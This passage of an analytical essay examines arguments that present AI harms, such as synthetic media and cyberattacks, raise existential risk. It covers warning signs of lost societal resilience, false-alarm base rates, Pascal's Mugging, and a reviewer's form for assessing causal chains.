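Bales has two good answers. First, high rents have existed for a long time without destroying civilisation, whereas AI is new, growing quickly and spreading into armies, laboratories and markets at the same time. Second, he says only that the threat deserves further evaluation, and expressly does not claim to have shown that it calls for mitigation. Plausibility is enough to justify a few months of research, which cost little, but before a large programme is justified, somebody should at least estimate the threat's contribution to the risk of catastrophe to the nearest factor of ten and compare it with that of other harms.

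### What would count as a warning sign

Kasirzadeh answers the charge of unpredictability partly by proposing to monitor accumulating harms, much as financial regulators watch for risks building up across banks. But she lists early warning signals among the open questions, and without them monitors could read almost any bad news as confirmation.

Ecologists have studied how a lake close to a sudden change of state tends to recover more slowly from small disturbances. Slower recovery might also be a warning sign in societies. If AI is wearing down society's resilience, recovery from similar shocks should take longer over time. Monitors could record how many days hospitals need to restore their systems after cyberattacks of comparable size, or how long trust in election officials stays low after a widely shared fake. They would have to allow for changes in the attacks themselves, since a slower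 recovery might only mean that the attackers had improved.

A sign is informative only if somebody fixes the measure, threshold and date beforehand and says what its absence would show. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is a possible model. It publishes forecasts about AI from experts, a forecasting community and AI systems, and tracks how each question turns out. Defenders of the accumulative hypothesis could post similar questions, such as whether the median hospital recovery will take twice as long in 2030 as in 2026. If most of their signs failed to appear, they should lower their estimate.

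Even a good warning sign would produce many false alarms. Imagine that 1 per cent of societies are heading for collapse, and that the sign appears in 60 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest. A society that shows the sign then has about a 3 per cent chance of collapse, three times the starting figure. That might justify stockpiles and spare hospital capacity, but it would hardly justify emergency powers.

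The other half of Kasirzadeh's answer is simulation, but a simulation can't test its own assumptions. Before anyone relies on a model of cascading collapse, it should reproduce some recoveries, such as the return of world output to its previous level within two years of the start of Covid-19. This would rule out models in which every shock ends in disaster.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

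Even a contribution as small as 0.15 in a million comes to about 1,200 expected deaths per decade if the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. Someone who also counts 10 million billion people who might live in the future gets 1.5 billion expected deaths per decade. The chain can then seem more urgent than almost any ordinary problem, however weak the evidence for it.

Many philosophers distrust this kind of reasoning. In Nick Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. However little Pascal believes him, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Someone who invents a large enough reward can therefore exploit anyone who always chooses the option with the highest expected value.

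Small probabilities can still matter. People sensibly wear seat belts even when a crash is very unlikely, and they know from crash records how large the danger is and that belts reduce it. The estimate for AI in media lacks such evidence. Its mean depends on the upper parts of four ranges based largely on judgment, and it is unclear whether changing the feeds would help or harm. Multiplying by the number of future people makes the possible harm as enormous as the possible benefit. A funder can therefore take small probabilities seriously in general without basing funding decisions on this one.

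A common and correct reply is that present harms deserve action whether or not they lead to catastrophe. For most of them, this is the stronger argument. Governments can act on losses from cybercrime, for example, without estimating the probability of a nuclear winter. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI reached nearly $21 billion in 2025, more than double the 2022 figure, and Bales cites the £92 million that the WannaCry attack cost Britain's health service.

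But anyone who gives this reply also concedes that the causal chain adds little to the case. Relying on present benefits can also change which remedy to choose. A bank that delays suspicious transfers may prevent a great deal of fraud without making anyone less hostile to the other party. Campaigners who justify a project by its present benefits should choose the version with the greatest present benefits, and shouldn't describe it as protection against extinction unless they have estimated that effect separately.

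### A form for reviewers

A reviewer can use the form below to assess any argument that a present harm raises existential risk. The right-hand column is filled in for the route through nuclear war.

| Item | What to establish | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Is the harm said to be a risk factor, a large one, or the best one to reduce? Over what period, and ending in what? | AI in media is a risk factor for existential catastrophe from events that begin by the end of 2036 |
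| Comparison | What would be different if somebody reduced the harm, and who could do it? | The largest platforms switch to chronological feeds and stop recommending synthetic media; the main chatbots stop writing political messages aimed at individuals |
| Links | What is the risk difference for each link, and what evidence supports it? | Means of 3, 0.3, 13 and 1.3 percentage points; experiments support the first, mixed indirect evidence the second, wargames and past crises the third, and mostly judgment the fourth |
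| Joins | Does each link start from the same variable, population and period as the one before it ends with? Could anything bypass a link? | Thermometer ratings differ from V-Dem's scale; fake videos and war footage could affect war directly |
| Dependence | What could strengthen or weaken several links at once? Are the errors shared? | Poor communication between the powers; one analyst's outlook across all four estimates |
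| Range | What are the mean, the 90 per cent range and the probability of a negative contribution? Which routes are missing? | 0.15 in a million per decade; −0.5 to 1.2 with independent errors; 44 per cent; routes through weak institutions may be larger |
| Weakest point | Which link would change the conclusion most, and what evidence would settle it? | Hostility to war; a study of whether divided countries reject compromises more often in crises |
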